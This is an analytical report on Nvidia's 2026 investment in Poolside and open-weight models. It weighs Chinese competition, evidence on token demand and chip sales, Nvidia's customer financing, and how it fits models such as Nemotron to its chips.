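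Nemotron 3 Ultra fell to 38 and K2.6 to 43 on version 4.1 because the new tests were harder. On this version, the real gap between Nemotron and K3 was 19 points. Before K3's release, Nemotron's gap with the best Chinese open-weight model had already grown from 6 points in early June, when DeepSeek's preview and another Chinese model, MiniMax M3, led with 44, to 13 in mid-June, when the Chinese company Z AI released GLM-5.2.

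Nvidia had also lost its lead among American developers of open-weights models. On 15 July, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) put Inkling three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron. This was hardly a defeat for Nvidia, since Thinking Machines belongs to its Nemotron Coalition. Inkling was still 16 points behind K3, which came out the next day.

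The Journal named only DeepSeek and Kimi K3, but Nvidia had other Chinese competitors. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted on 17 August that an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters had scored within a point of DeepSeek's flagship. It was a twentieth of the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra and scored about 14 points higher. K3 is too large for most companies to run, but a 27-billion-parameter model fits on a good laptop if its weights are compressed, so Qwen was probably the more serious competitor for many users.

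Nemotron's deficit varied widely between benchmarks. SemiAnalysis compares the scores Nvidia and DeepSeek published, though each company tested its own model. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, Nemotron scored 86.8% and DeepSeek's April preview scored 87.5%. On BrowseComp, which requires a model to search the web persistently for obscure facts, Nemotron scored 44.4% and the preview scored 83.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Nemotron scored 56.4%, more than 30 points below the scores Moonshot and DeepSeek reported for their latest models.

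Nvidia's model nearly matched DeepSeek's in knowledge but was much worse at completing tasks autonomously, which was Poolside's strength. However, Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench, well below the Chinese models, so Nvidia would have to improve on Poolside's methods as well as copy them.

Nemotron did have advantages. It produced more than 300 tokens a second on one hosting service, where models of similar size from DeepSeek and Moonshot managed 50 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Speed matters to a company that serves millions of short requests, though it matters less if the model fails at the task. Nvidia also published the training data and recipes, as *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* points out, while DeepSeek and Moonshot did not release their data.

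### Who was using the Chinese models?

Most accounts of how widely Chinese models are used start with download counts on Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year, a larger share than any other country's. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5% and dates the period from February 2025 to February 2026. The 41% figure, which Tao and others cite in connection with the Poolside deal, therefore predates both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

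It is also unclear what the 41% is a share of. Hugging Face writes in the same report that models from individuals and groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads. Half, 41% and 36.5% add up to more than 100%, so they can't all be shares of the same total. If the 41% leaves out models without a clear home country, the Chinese share of all downloads was closer to a fifth. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a separate count of popular new models in 2025, in which China had 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. China leads in both counts, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

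Alibaba's figure is larger. The company disclosed in August that people had downloaded its open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months, according to Tao. The figure is self-reported and doesn't include DeepSeek or Kimi.

Downloads are a poor measure of use because Hugging Face counts requests for files, not people or work done. A testing system that fetches a model every time it runs can add hundreds of downloads in a day. A bank that downloads a model once and serves its whole staff from that copy adds one. Someone who uses DeepSeek through its app adds none. Automated coding agents now fetch models too, adding downloads that are weak evidence of how many people use a model.

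The most downloaded models are also much smaller than K3. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. Developers use such small models for jobs like sorting text or searching documents. Alibaba's Qwen had become the most common starting point for modified versions. A high Chinese share of downloads is good evidence that developers are used to building on Chinese models, but weak evidence that K3 or DeepSeek was taking business from anyone.

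Tokens would be a better measure, because they count the work models do. Marketplaces that pass requests to many models can count the tokens they handle, but they miss models that companies run on their own servers, which is where open weights are most useful. Huang said in January 2026 that open models produced one in four of all tokens, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) repeats. His figure covers open models from every country, and he had a reason to want it to be high. Use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June 2026 alone, according to a Mozilla report that Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* summarises.

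Named customers are better evidence than any of these totals. According to Tao, Bloomberg reported on 20 August that Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had adopted Chinese models running on local servers, which it attributed to aggressive pricing. Tao does not report how much of the companies' AI work the models did, and a large company may use several models for different jobs.

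American technology companies were also selling access to the models. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) page offers DeepSeek's smaller model through Microsoft's cloud, with Microsoft handling billing and security. Nvidia was also willing to offer DeepSeek's models to its customers. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) page shows that its developer site began hosting that model on 24 August, two days after the Journal reported that Nvidia wanted a model to compete with DeepSeek.

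### Why had American companies left the field open?

The largest American laboratories had the skill to release a model as good as K3 but chose not to. *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind left room for DeepSeek and Kimi by putting most of their resources into closed models and not publishing their best ones.

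Laboratories that keep their model weights private do so mostly for commercial reasons. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on research and training recovers the money by charging for access. Once it publishes the weights, any cloud company can offer the same model and charge little more than the cost of running it. Laboratories also worry about misuse, since they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Nvidia is in a different position because it earns its money from chips.

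OpenAI and Google did publish some models, but much weaker ones. On version 4.1 of the index, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 24, while its closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 29. Meta's Llama models had once led the field, but according to daily.dev, Qwen overtook Llama as the model companies most often run themselves.

That left newer American companies such as Poolside, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, which had far less computing power but were improving. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#23)* that many people had expected rising costs to leave only a few developers, but more companies were training strong models instead. Within weeks of that article, however, Poolside stopped trying to build frontier models because it lacked the money and chips.

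### Did Nvidia act under pressure?

Chinese commentators mostly read the Poolside deal as a response to Chinese success. Tao quotes two of them in the *Global Times*, a state outlet with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their comments were fairly measured. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, called the deal a defensive move that Nvidia might drop once the pressure eased, and said the largest American laboratories had not changed course. He also expected American companies to catch up partly by borrowing designs that Chinese companies had published.

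Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance in Beijing, thought pressure from Chinese companies was only part of the reason Nvidia backed Poolside. He saw a deeper worry in the growing talk of an AI bubble, because Nvidia depends on everyone expecting chip purchases to continue. He also claimed that Chinese developers did not need Nvidia's chips for training. Moonshot's model card at least shows that the company still had some, because it ran several of K3's tests on Nvidia's H20.

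Neither man had inside knowledge of the deal. Better evidence for the defensive reading comes from Nvidia itself. 量子位 reports that the company's vice president for applied deep learning research had said the main purpose of developing Nemotron was to ensure Nvidia continued to exist. The timing also fits, since K3 came out five weeks before the deal became public, and Nvidia had declined to rescue Poolside the previous winter, when the gap was smaller. But nobody has reported when the talks began, so K3 may have sped up a decision Nvidia had already made.

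Huang told Axios in July that there was "zero possibility" of China driving American companies out, that the Chinese models were excellent, and that Americans should use them. He argued that open models introduce more people to AI, and that many of them will later pay for closed models because they are more convenient and perform better. He was opposing proposals to ban Chinese models, so he had reason to play down the danger. Still, the record of the previous three years partly supports him. Open models caught up with closed ones for a while after DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, but never took a clear lead, as the investor Tunguz (2026) observes.

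People also dispute how much of K3's strength was Moonshot's own. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling an American model. If he was right, Moonshot might struggle to keep up without access to new American models. That would reassure OpenAI and Anthropic more than Nvidia, because a developer choosing among open models in August 2026 could still download K3.

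Huang was probably right that American companies as a whole were in no danger of losing their lead in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI still had the best models and were releasing new ones every few weeks. But among models anyone could download, Chinese companies were far ahead, and Nvidia was the American company with the most money and chips to spend on catching up.

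## How could free models increase the demand for computing?

Five days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Jensen Huang told Axios that investors had misunderstood it. They had sold Nvidia's shares because a cheap, capable model might reduce demand for chips. Huang argued the reverse. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said, and for data centres too. He expected people to use good AI more, wherever it came from. As a result, he said, "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*).

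Huang was defending Chinese models a month before the Poolside deal became public. But if he was right, Nvidia also had a reason to pay for a free model of its own.

### Why a cheaper model can sell more chips

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. Cheaper petrol makes driving cheaper, so carmakers sell more cars. AI models and chips are complements too. A company that uses AI to answer its customers' questions needs both. If the model is free, the company can use the savings to answer more questions, which takes more computing.

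The comparison with petrol has a limit, because a model may be cheaper precisely because it needs fewer chips. The number of chips that running models requires over any period is:

chips needed = tokens generated × computation per token ÷ computation one chip delivers

The formula doesn't include price, but a price cut changes the number of tokens people buy. The effect on demand for chips then depends on why the price fell. In the two hypothetical cases below, the price of a million tokens falls from $5 to $1.

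Free models could increase the demand for computing by cutting developers' profit margins, which lowers prices. Suppose a developer charges $5 for tokens that cost $1 to compute. If someone then publishes an equally good open-weight model, competition pushes the price down to $1. Each token still takes as much computation as before, so if use rises by half, the number of chips needed also rises by half. Any increase in use therefore helps Nvidia.

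Suppose the whole $5 pays for computation, and engineers find a way to produce each token with a fifth as much computation. If use triples, the number of chips needed falls to three fifths of what it was. Nvidia gains only if use rises more than fivefold.

The increase in use depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, cutting the price to a fifth multiplies use by 5^*e*. The table shows use and chip demand after the cut as multiples of their starting levels.

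| Elasticity | Use | Chips needed, thinner margins | Chips needed, less computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 2.2 |

With an elasticity above 1, greater efficiency raises total consumption, which economists call the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

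The Chinese developers lowered prices both by giving away the weights, which reduces profit margins, and by cutting the computation needed per token. On very long inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, so people would have to generate about 3.7 times as many tokens to keep the same number of chips busy.

Free models may well increase the demand for computing, because newer models use far more tokens for each task. This was Huang's first answer to investors who had sold Nvidia's shares over DeepSeek. In March 2025 he said that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need much more computing power (Fortune, 2025). Poolside's Laguna S 2.1, for example, needs little computation per token but generates a great many tokens on hard tasks.

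But Huang's argument leaves out training. Developers of closed models spend much of their income on it, and therefore on chips. Suppose the developer in the thinner-margins case had been spending $3 of its $4 margin on training its next model. Each million tokens then funded $4 of computing, $1 to run the model and $3 to train its successor. After the price cut, each million tokens funds only $1, so use has to rise fourfold just to keep total spending on computing the same.

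OpenAI and Anthropic are Nvidia customers, and both have warned Washington about Chinese open models. If Huang is wrong that many users will keep paying for closed models, free models could reduce the revenue Nvidia gets from its best customers.

### What happened after the two sell-offs?

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. It had estimated that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, far less than most investors thought such a model required. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that AI would need less computation than expected and that customers would find they had ordered too many chips.

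Nvidia's quarterly revenue kept growing. It was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before the fall, and Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the latest figure.

Nvidia's shares fell again after K3 came out in July 2026, but that episode is weaker evidence. The company's revenue rose 20% from the quarter that ended ten days after K3's release to the next one. But customers order AI chips months ahead, so they had probably decided on most of those purchases before they heard of K3.

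The share price is no better a test. Nvidia lost $2.6 trillion of market value in the seven weeks to 20 November, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). By then investors had other worries, including an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Huang's resignation, which lasted 11 days (Betz, 2026, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*).

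The DeepSeek episode shows that anyone who sold in January 2025 expecting chip sales to collapse was wrong, but not that cheap open models caused the growth. Over the same 21 months, American companies trained much larger closed models, many more people started using them, and AI agents began doing long tasks that use huge numbers of tokens. Nvidia also introduced faster chips and helped its customers borrow. All of this would have raised Nvidia's sales even if DeepSeek had never published anything.

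Nvidia's breakdown of sales by customer type is slightly more relevant. In the October quarter it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscale customers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies. It sold $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, up 195% from a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Total data-centre revenue rose 110%, so hyperscale sales must have grown by about 70%.

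The faster-growing group includes the businesses that Huang expects open models to bring in, but it also includes AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which rent chips to closed-model developers.

Rising rental prices also suggest that efficient models were not leaving chips idle, since chips that nobody needs should get cheaper to rent. Even though the H100 dates from 2022, the price of renting one on a one-year contract rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to Nvidia. Nvidia chose these figures to persuade investors to lend against its chips, and they predate K3.

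Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, excluding any sales of data-centre computing chips to China. That is 12% more than in the October quarter, but the new quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would grow by only about 4%.

### How does token use respond to price?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this question more directly using OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model there at different prices, which change from day to day. The paper compares these companies' offers, which removes differences in quality because the model is identical, and estimates elasticities just above 1.

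The estimated elasticity is above 1, but it covers only one model at one host. If it held for the whole market, chip demand would rise even in the less-computation case, which would be good for Nvidia. The market's elasticity should be lower, because when a host cuts its price, some of its new traffic comes from other hosts and adds nothing to total use. Demirer and colleagues concluded that a Jevons paradox was unlikely in the short run.

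The long run could be different. Daily price changes affect where developers send their existing requests, but measuring that effect misses any product that a company builds a year later because tokens have become cheap. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how lower costs can make AI worth using for new kinds of work. If using AI to check a contract saves a company $2 of labour, the company won't pay $3 for it, but at $1 it may have AI check every contract.

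Some evidence suggests that buyers spend their savings on more AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 fell about a thousandfold, while the average price per token stayed roughly constant because people moved to better models. They also cite an estimate from the venture firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) notes that the average price is based on list prices, so customers who received discounts may have paid less.

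The results for open models are less encouraging. They cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, but in the same study they consistently handled less than 30% of tokens, and their share had fallen since August 2025. Such a small share despite a tenfold price difference suggests that price was not the main factor in choosing a model. However, it was reassuring for anyone worried that open models would ruin the companies that buy the most chips.

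*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, found a much weaker response to price. Models that cost 10% less were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, which corresponds to the elasticity of 0.06 in the table. This almost certainly underestimates the effect of a price cut, because the study compared different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular.

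The study also found some signs of a Jevons paradox. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 were very cheap and very heavily used, though the study didn't test whether the low price was the cause. More than half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling. Few people would pay premium prices for that much role-play, so much of this use was probably new demand.

Nvidia needs new demand, and models differ a lot in how much they create. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly took traffic from older versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately taking traffic from other models. Both were cheap closed models, so a model doesn't have to be open to bring in new use.

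On the available evidence, a free model that removes a developer's margin should increase demand for the chips needed to run AI. A free model that needs far less computation probably reduces that demand at first and may increase it later.

### Does one token in four come from an open model?

Huang's estimate that open models generate about one in four tokens appears in many articles about Nvidia's strategy. Webull's *Jensen Huang's Push for Open-Weight AI Models Is Really a Bet* uses it to argue that more open models mean more Nvidia chips, but gives no source or method for the estimate.

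The figure is reasonable for OpenRouter, where Aubakirova and colleagues put the open share at about a third in late 2025 and Demirer and colleagues put it below 30%. But OpenRouter's data excludes ChatGPT use, which makes the open share look too high, and what companies run on their own servers, which makes it look too low.

OpenRouter's traffic is also tiny. It handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Google said that October that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion a month. If open models handled a quarter of all tokens, they would process at least a third as many as Google alone, or more than 430 trillion a month. That is over four times OpenRouter's traffic for all of 2025. Chinese services and private servers might make up the difference, but OpenRouter's data doesn't show whether they do.

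Even if Huang is right that open models account for a quarter of tokens, they may not use a quarter of chips. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as closed models' tokens, open models would account for about 3% of spending. Their share of computation would be higher, because part of the price difference is profit margin. If each of their tokens took half as much computation as a closed model's, that share would be about 14%.

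### How much extra business would pay for the deal?

Nvidia's gross margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, meaning it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. At that margin, it would need about $9.4 billion of extra sales (7 ÷ 0.748) to recover the $7 billion it committed to Poolside. That is about 2% of a year's sales at the quarter's pace of $463 billion a year, or a little over a week's worth.

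The sales Nvidia needs to recover its spending change only modestly under different assumptions. Nvidia expected its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, which would raise the sales needed to about $9.8 billion. If the $1 billion of Poolside shares keep their value, Nvidia has to recover only the $6 billion fee, and $8 billion of sales would be enough.

Building models also costs money after the deal. To recover the whole $26 billion it reportedly planned to spend on open-weight models, Nvidia would need about $35 billion in extra sales, or 7.5% of its sales for a year. Nvidia could still add those sales over several years without anyone noticing the increase in its accounts.

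It is harder to show that a free Nvidia model would lead to extra chip sales. A company that replaces Kimi K3 with an Nvidia model on the same Nvidia chips buys no new chips. The Chinese models were already free to download, so by Huang's argument Nvidia was getting much of the benefit of free AI without paying for it. A Poolside-built model would add to demand only if it did something better than the Chinese models or reached customers who couldn't or wouldn't use them.

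How much Nvidia gains from extra demand also depends on supply. As long as it can sell every chip it can get made, more demand leads to longer queues or higher prices, not more chips sold. That may change, because Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. It will have many more chips to sell, so new customers will be worth more to it.

So the extra demand for computing could easily justify the price of the deal, but nobody will be able to confirm this from Nvidia's revenue, because a 2% effect is too small to detect in sales that double in a year.

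### Financing the customers

In the same month as the Poolside deal, Nvidia put far more money behind a more direct way of selling chips. On 10 August, it announced a plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that special-purpose companies would borrow money using the computing equipment as collateral, then lease the computing power to Nvidia's customers.

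Outside investors provide the money, but Nvidia may support up to 25% of a project by covering part of the loss if the equipment ends up worth less than expected. On a $10 billion project, that is as much as $2.5 billion. If Nvidia gave the maximum support to $500 billion of projects, it could lose up to $125 billion, about 18 times what it committed to Poolside.

A week later, Nvidia (2026) agreed to provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of a data-centre campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The guarantee covers an initial 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, which should start to come online in 2028, and Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing there. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's data centres could reach $105 billion.

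Brush and colleagues cite a July Bloomberg report that Nvidia was in talks to finance even more, $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases for the Ohio project. Nvidia would need $9.4 billion of sales to pay for the Poolside deal, less than 3% of that amount.

Critics call these arrangements circular because Nvidia supports purchases that it then counts as revenue, and the growing revenue makes the next deal easier to finance. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management told Bloomberg that Nvidia had in effect made its product cheaper without cutting prices. He thought this made future demand more sensitive to credit conditions and raised questions about how much of the demand was real.

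Wall Street was mostly favourable. *Nvidia wants your pension fund in the AI trade* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley and Bank of America both considered Nvidia's chips unusually easy to finance, though the technology analyst Ben Thompson was nervous about tying investments meant to be safe to GPUs.

Nvidia responded that the $500 billion plan was designed to address the concern about circularity, because outside investors would provide the capital and judge each project's customers, cash flow and resale value for themselves. Nvidia also said that the demand was real and came from AI laboratories, startups, businesses, cloud companies and governments.

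This is a fair answer where outsiders bear the risk. If Apollo lends its clients' money and loses it, Nvidia hasn't paid for its own chips. The answer is weaker where Nvidia provides a guarantee, because the lender then has less reason to check whether the customer can pay. If AI companies earned too little to pay their leases, Nvidia would also have to cover the guaranteed losses just as its chip sales were falling.

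Reports of the SEC investigation focus on how Nvidia reported its sales by country and don't connect the investigation to any of this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* notes that even the link to Nvidia's sales reporting is unclear.

The Poolside deal is mostly not circular. The $6 billion fee goes to Poolside's investors, who have no particular reason to spend it on GPUs. The 2025 plan was much closer to what the critics describe, because Nvidia's investment would have helped Poolside pay for its cluster of Nvidia chips.

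Open models could still make Nvidia's financing safer. Nvidia tells lenders that its chips are good collateral because another customer can use them if the first one fails. If OpenAI couldn't pay for its data centres, few other companies would have a closed model large enough to fill them. Businesses running open models would be among the most likely replacements, so Nvidia benefits from having as many of them as possible.

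## How could an open-weight model protect Nvidia's share of chip sales?

Nvidia's AI chip sales equal total spending on AI chips multiplied by Nvidia's share of that spending. If total spending doubled while Nvidia's share fell from 80% to 60%, its sales would still rise by half, so record revenue doesn't prove that Nvidia isn't losing share to competitors.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August 2026 that the company was gaining share as people used more closed and open models. She gave no figure for the whole market, but two of her forecasts on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) allow a rough check. She expected capital spending by the five largest hyperscale companies to rise about 63%, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, and Nvidia's revenue to grow about 70% over nearly the same period. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it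 beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November, as interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, she raised the revenue forecast to 75%.

Nvidia therefore seems to have expected to keep or slightly increase its share of these companies' budgets. The check is rough because capital spending also covers land, buildings and power, and part of Nvidia's growth would come from higher prices.

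An open-weight model could protect Nvidia's share of chip sales by creating customers who don't design their own chips, by running best on Nvidia's hardware, or by keeping buyers away from models tuned for chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

### Who buys Nvidia's chips?

In the quarter that ended in July 2026, one direct customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $15.4 billion. Nvidia didn't name the customer, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Over the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, according to Hudson Labs, or 44% of $177.8 billion in total. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that two customers made up 39% of a quarter's revenue.

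These percentages are limited evidence of who uses the chips, because the direct customers in NVIDIA's *Segment Information* include distributors and the manufacturers that build servers for other companies. A single manufacturer may supply several clouds, any of which may also buy through other manufacturers.

The percentages also vary with the timing of orders. American companies must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue. If only one customer reached that level in the July quarter, the customer that provided 15% of revenue over the half-year must have provided about a fifth in the previous quarter.

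Nvidia's own breakdown of its data-centre sales is more useful. The table shows selected quarters from NVIDIA's *Revenue by Market Platform*, with the October 2026 figures from secwatch.observer. The other buyers are AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale ($ billion) | Other buyers ($ billion) | Other buyers' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
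| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

Nvidia's dependence on hyperscale companies rose sharply between 2024 and late 2025, then fell. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Kress put the other buyers at roughly half of the total in August, which slightly overstated their share. She expected them to provide most of the growth in the October quarter too, but hyperscale sales grew by $11.4 billion and sales to the other buyers by $7.2 billion.

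The hyperscale companies are the customers most able to replace Nvidia's GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium alongside Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would get access to up to a million TPUs, and Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic the same month.

OpenAI agreed that October to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that it would design with Broadcom. By August 2026 it had presented one, Jalapeño. On Nvidia's call, the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya mentioned OpenAI's claim that the chip was better than Blackwell, the generation of GPUs Nvidia was then selling in large numbers.

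Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% gives hyperscalers a good reason to develop their own chips, because a custom chip can be worse than a GPU and still save its owner money. If Nvidia earns its average margin on hyperscale sales, it made about $36.5 billion of gross profit from them in the July quarter.

### Why would users of open models buy GPUs?

The developer of a closed model chooses the chips for everyone who uses it. When a bank sends a request to Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic decides whether a GPU, a TPU or a Trainium chip processes it. If the bank runs an open-weight model instead, the bank or its cloud provider chooses the chip.

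Few banks could justify designing their own chip. Suppose the design costs $500 million and each finished chip saves $10,000 compared with a GPU, so the project breaks even at 50,000 chips. Amazon agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years, a rate of 50,000 in less than three weeks. A bank that needed only 500 chips would save $5 million, leaving it with a loss of $495 million.

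The bank would also find it hard to use another company's custom chips. Google and Amazon have mostly rented theirs out through their own clouds, which doesn't help a company that has to keep its data in its own building. Much of the public code for running and modifying open models was also written first for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming GPUs, and a small technical team will usually choose hardware that already runs that code.

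Regional clouds are in a similar position. Kress argued that a country may give a local cloud company land and power that it would never give a foreign hyperscale company. Nvidia can supply all of them because it doesn't run a competing cloud. Its sales to national AI projects, mainly through such clouds, more than tripled in a year. These companies have chips to rent but usually no frontier model of their own, so a good open-weight model gives them one to sell.

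Huang said that these buyers "don't buy custom chips". That is broadly true of the companies that order Nvidia's chips, but less true of those that use them. Kress said that hyperscale companies were among those renting extra capacity from AI clouds. If CoreWeave buys a GPU and rents it to a company with its own chip programme, Nvidia still counts that GPU among sales to other buyers.

Nvidia's sales of equipment to companies that run AI on their own premises also look fairly small. In the year to July, it sold $8 billion of this equipment to the car industry and $7 billion to finance, manufacturing and health care combined. Together that is about 5% of its $278 billion data-centre revenue for the year, and the car companies presumably used much of their share for self-driving software.

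If developers of closed models spent half of their chip budgets with Nvidia and users of open models spent 90%, moving $1 billion of chip spending from closed to open models would add $400 million to Nvidia's sales. The Poolside deal needs about $9.4 billion of extra sales to pay for itself, so about $23.5 billion of spending would have to move. The 50% is a guess, and the 90% is based on Huang's remark that "nearly all open models run on NVIDIA".

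Chinese models already bring Nvidia this benefit. A bank that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers needs GPUs just as much as one that runs Nemotron. Kress named eight leading families of open models that run on Nvidia's chips, and five of them were Chinese. So the argument about buyers is a much better explanation for Nvidia's interest in open weights than for its willingness to pay for an American model.

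A model built with Poolside's software would attract new buyers only among organisations that won't use a Chinese model, such as defence contractors, some governments and cautious banks. Poolside used to pursue these same customers.

The benefit would probably arrive late, too. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts showed demand doubling the next year, while Nvidia had the supply to grow by about 70%, which would leave about 15% of the demand unmet. Some of those customers will turn to AMD, Google or Amazon because Nvidia has no chips for them, however good Nemotron is. Kress expected the shortage to last until at least January 2028.

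### How does Nvidia fit a model to its chips?

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra entirely in NVFP4, a number format it developed for its Blackwell chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). NVFP4 uses 4 bits for each weight, rather than the 16 that developers have commonly used. Those 4 bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a wider range, each group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, and a second factor applies to the whole table of weights.

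Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.30. Ignoring the second factor, the group's scale is 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.12 ÷ 0.05 = 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the model calculates with 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 instead. A model trained with these rounding errors from the start can learn to tolerate them.

The shared scale adds half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.5 bits. At that size, all 550 billion of Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights would take up about 310 gigabytes, compared with 1,100 at 16 bits. Smaller weights speed up text generation because the chip spends much of its time fetching them from memory. Blackwell chips also have circuits that multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. A chip without these circuits has to convert the weights to a larger format first, so it still saves memory but doesn't get the faster arithmetic.

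Nvidia said the format made the model five times as efficient in throughput, the amount of text it can process in a given time. Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president for generative AI software, said the model had twice the maximum throughput of the best open base model. Briski's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of other design choices, such as how few of the model's weights are active for each token.

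Nvidia also fits its chips to its models. Briski has said that building models tests Nvidia's systems and shapes its hardware plans. In March 2026 she discussed the feedback between the company's model builders and chip designers on the Stack Overflow podcast episode *Even the chip makers are making LLMs* (2026). Six months earlier, Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied deep learning research, said that Nemotron's second goal, after supporting developers, was to help Nvidia design its systems, and that building the models helped the company answer design questions (NVIDIA, 2025).

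Chip designers have to decide years in advance which calculations a chip should do fastest. Before they devote part of a chip to 4-bit arithmetic in a format such as NVFP4, they need to know whether a large model trained that way will still be good. Nvidia can find out by training one. Otherwise it would depend more on what its customers told it, and some of them now design competing chips and have less reason to share their plans.

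Poolside's staff would be useful for this work whether or not their next model beat Kimi K3. They had trained models on thousands of Nvidia chips and built software that caught a machine producing arithmetic errors without any warning. Nvidia would want to find such faults before its customers do.

But a good fit with one chip doesn't stop anyone from running a model on another. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running DeepSeek's smaller model on a server with four AMD MI250 accelerators. DeepSeek stores most of that model's weights in a 4-bit format, but the MI250, which dates from 2021, has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The server still generated about 89 tokens a second for one user. With 64 users it generated 1,327 a second in total, or about 21 each, which is faster than most people read but slow for a coding agent.

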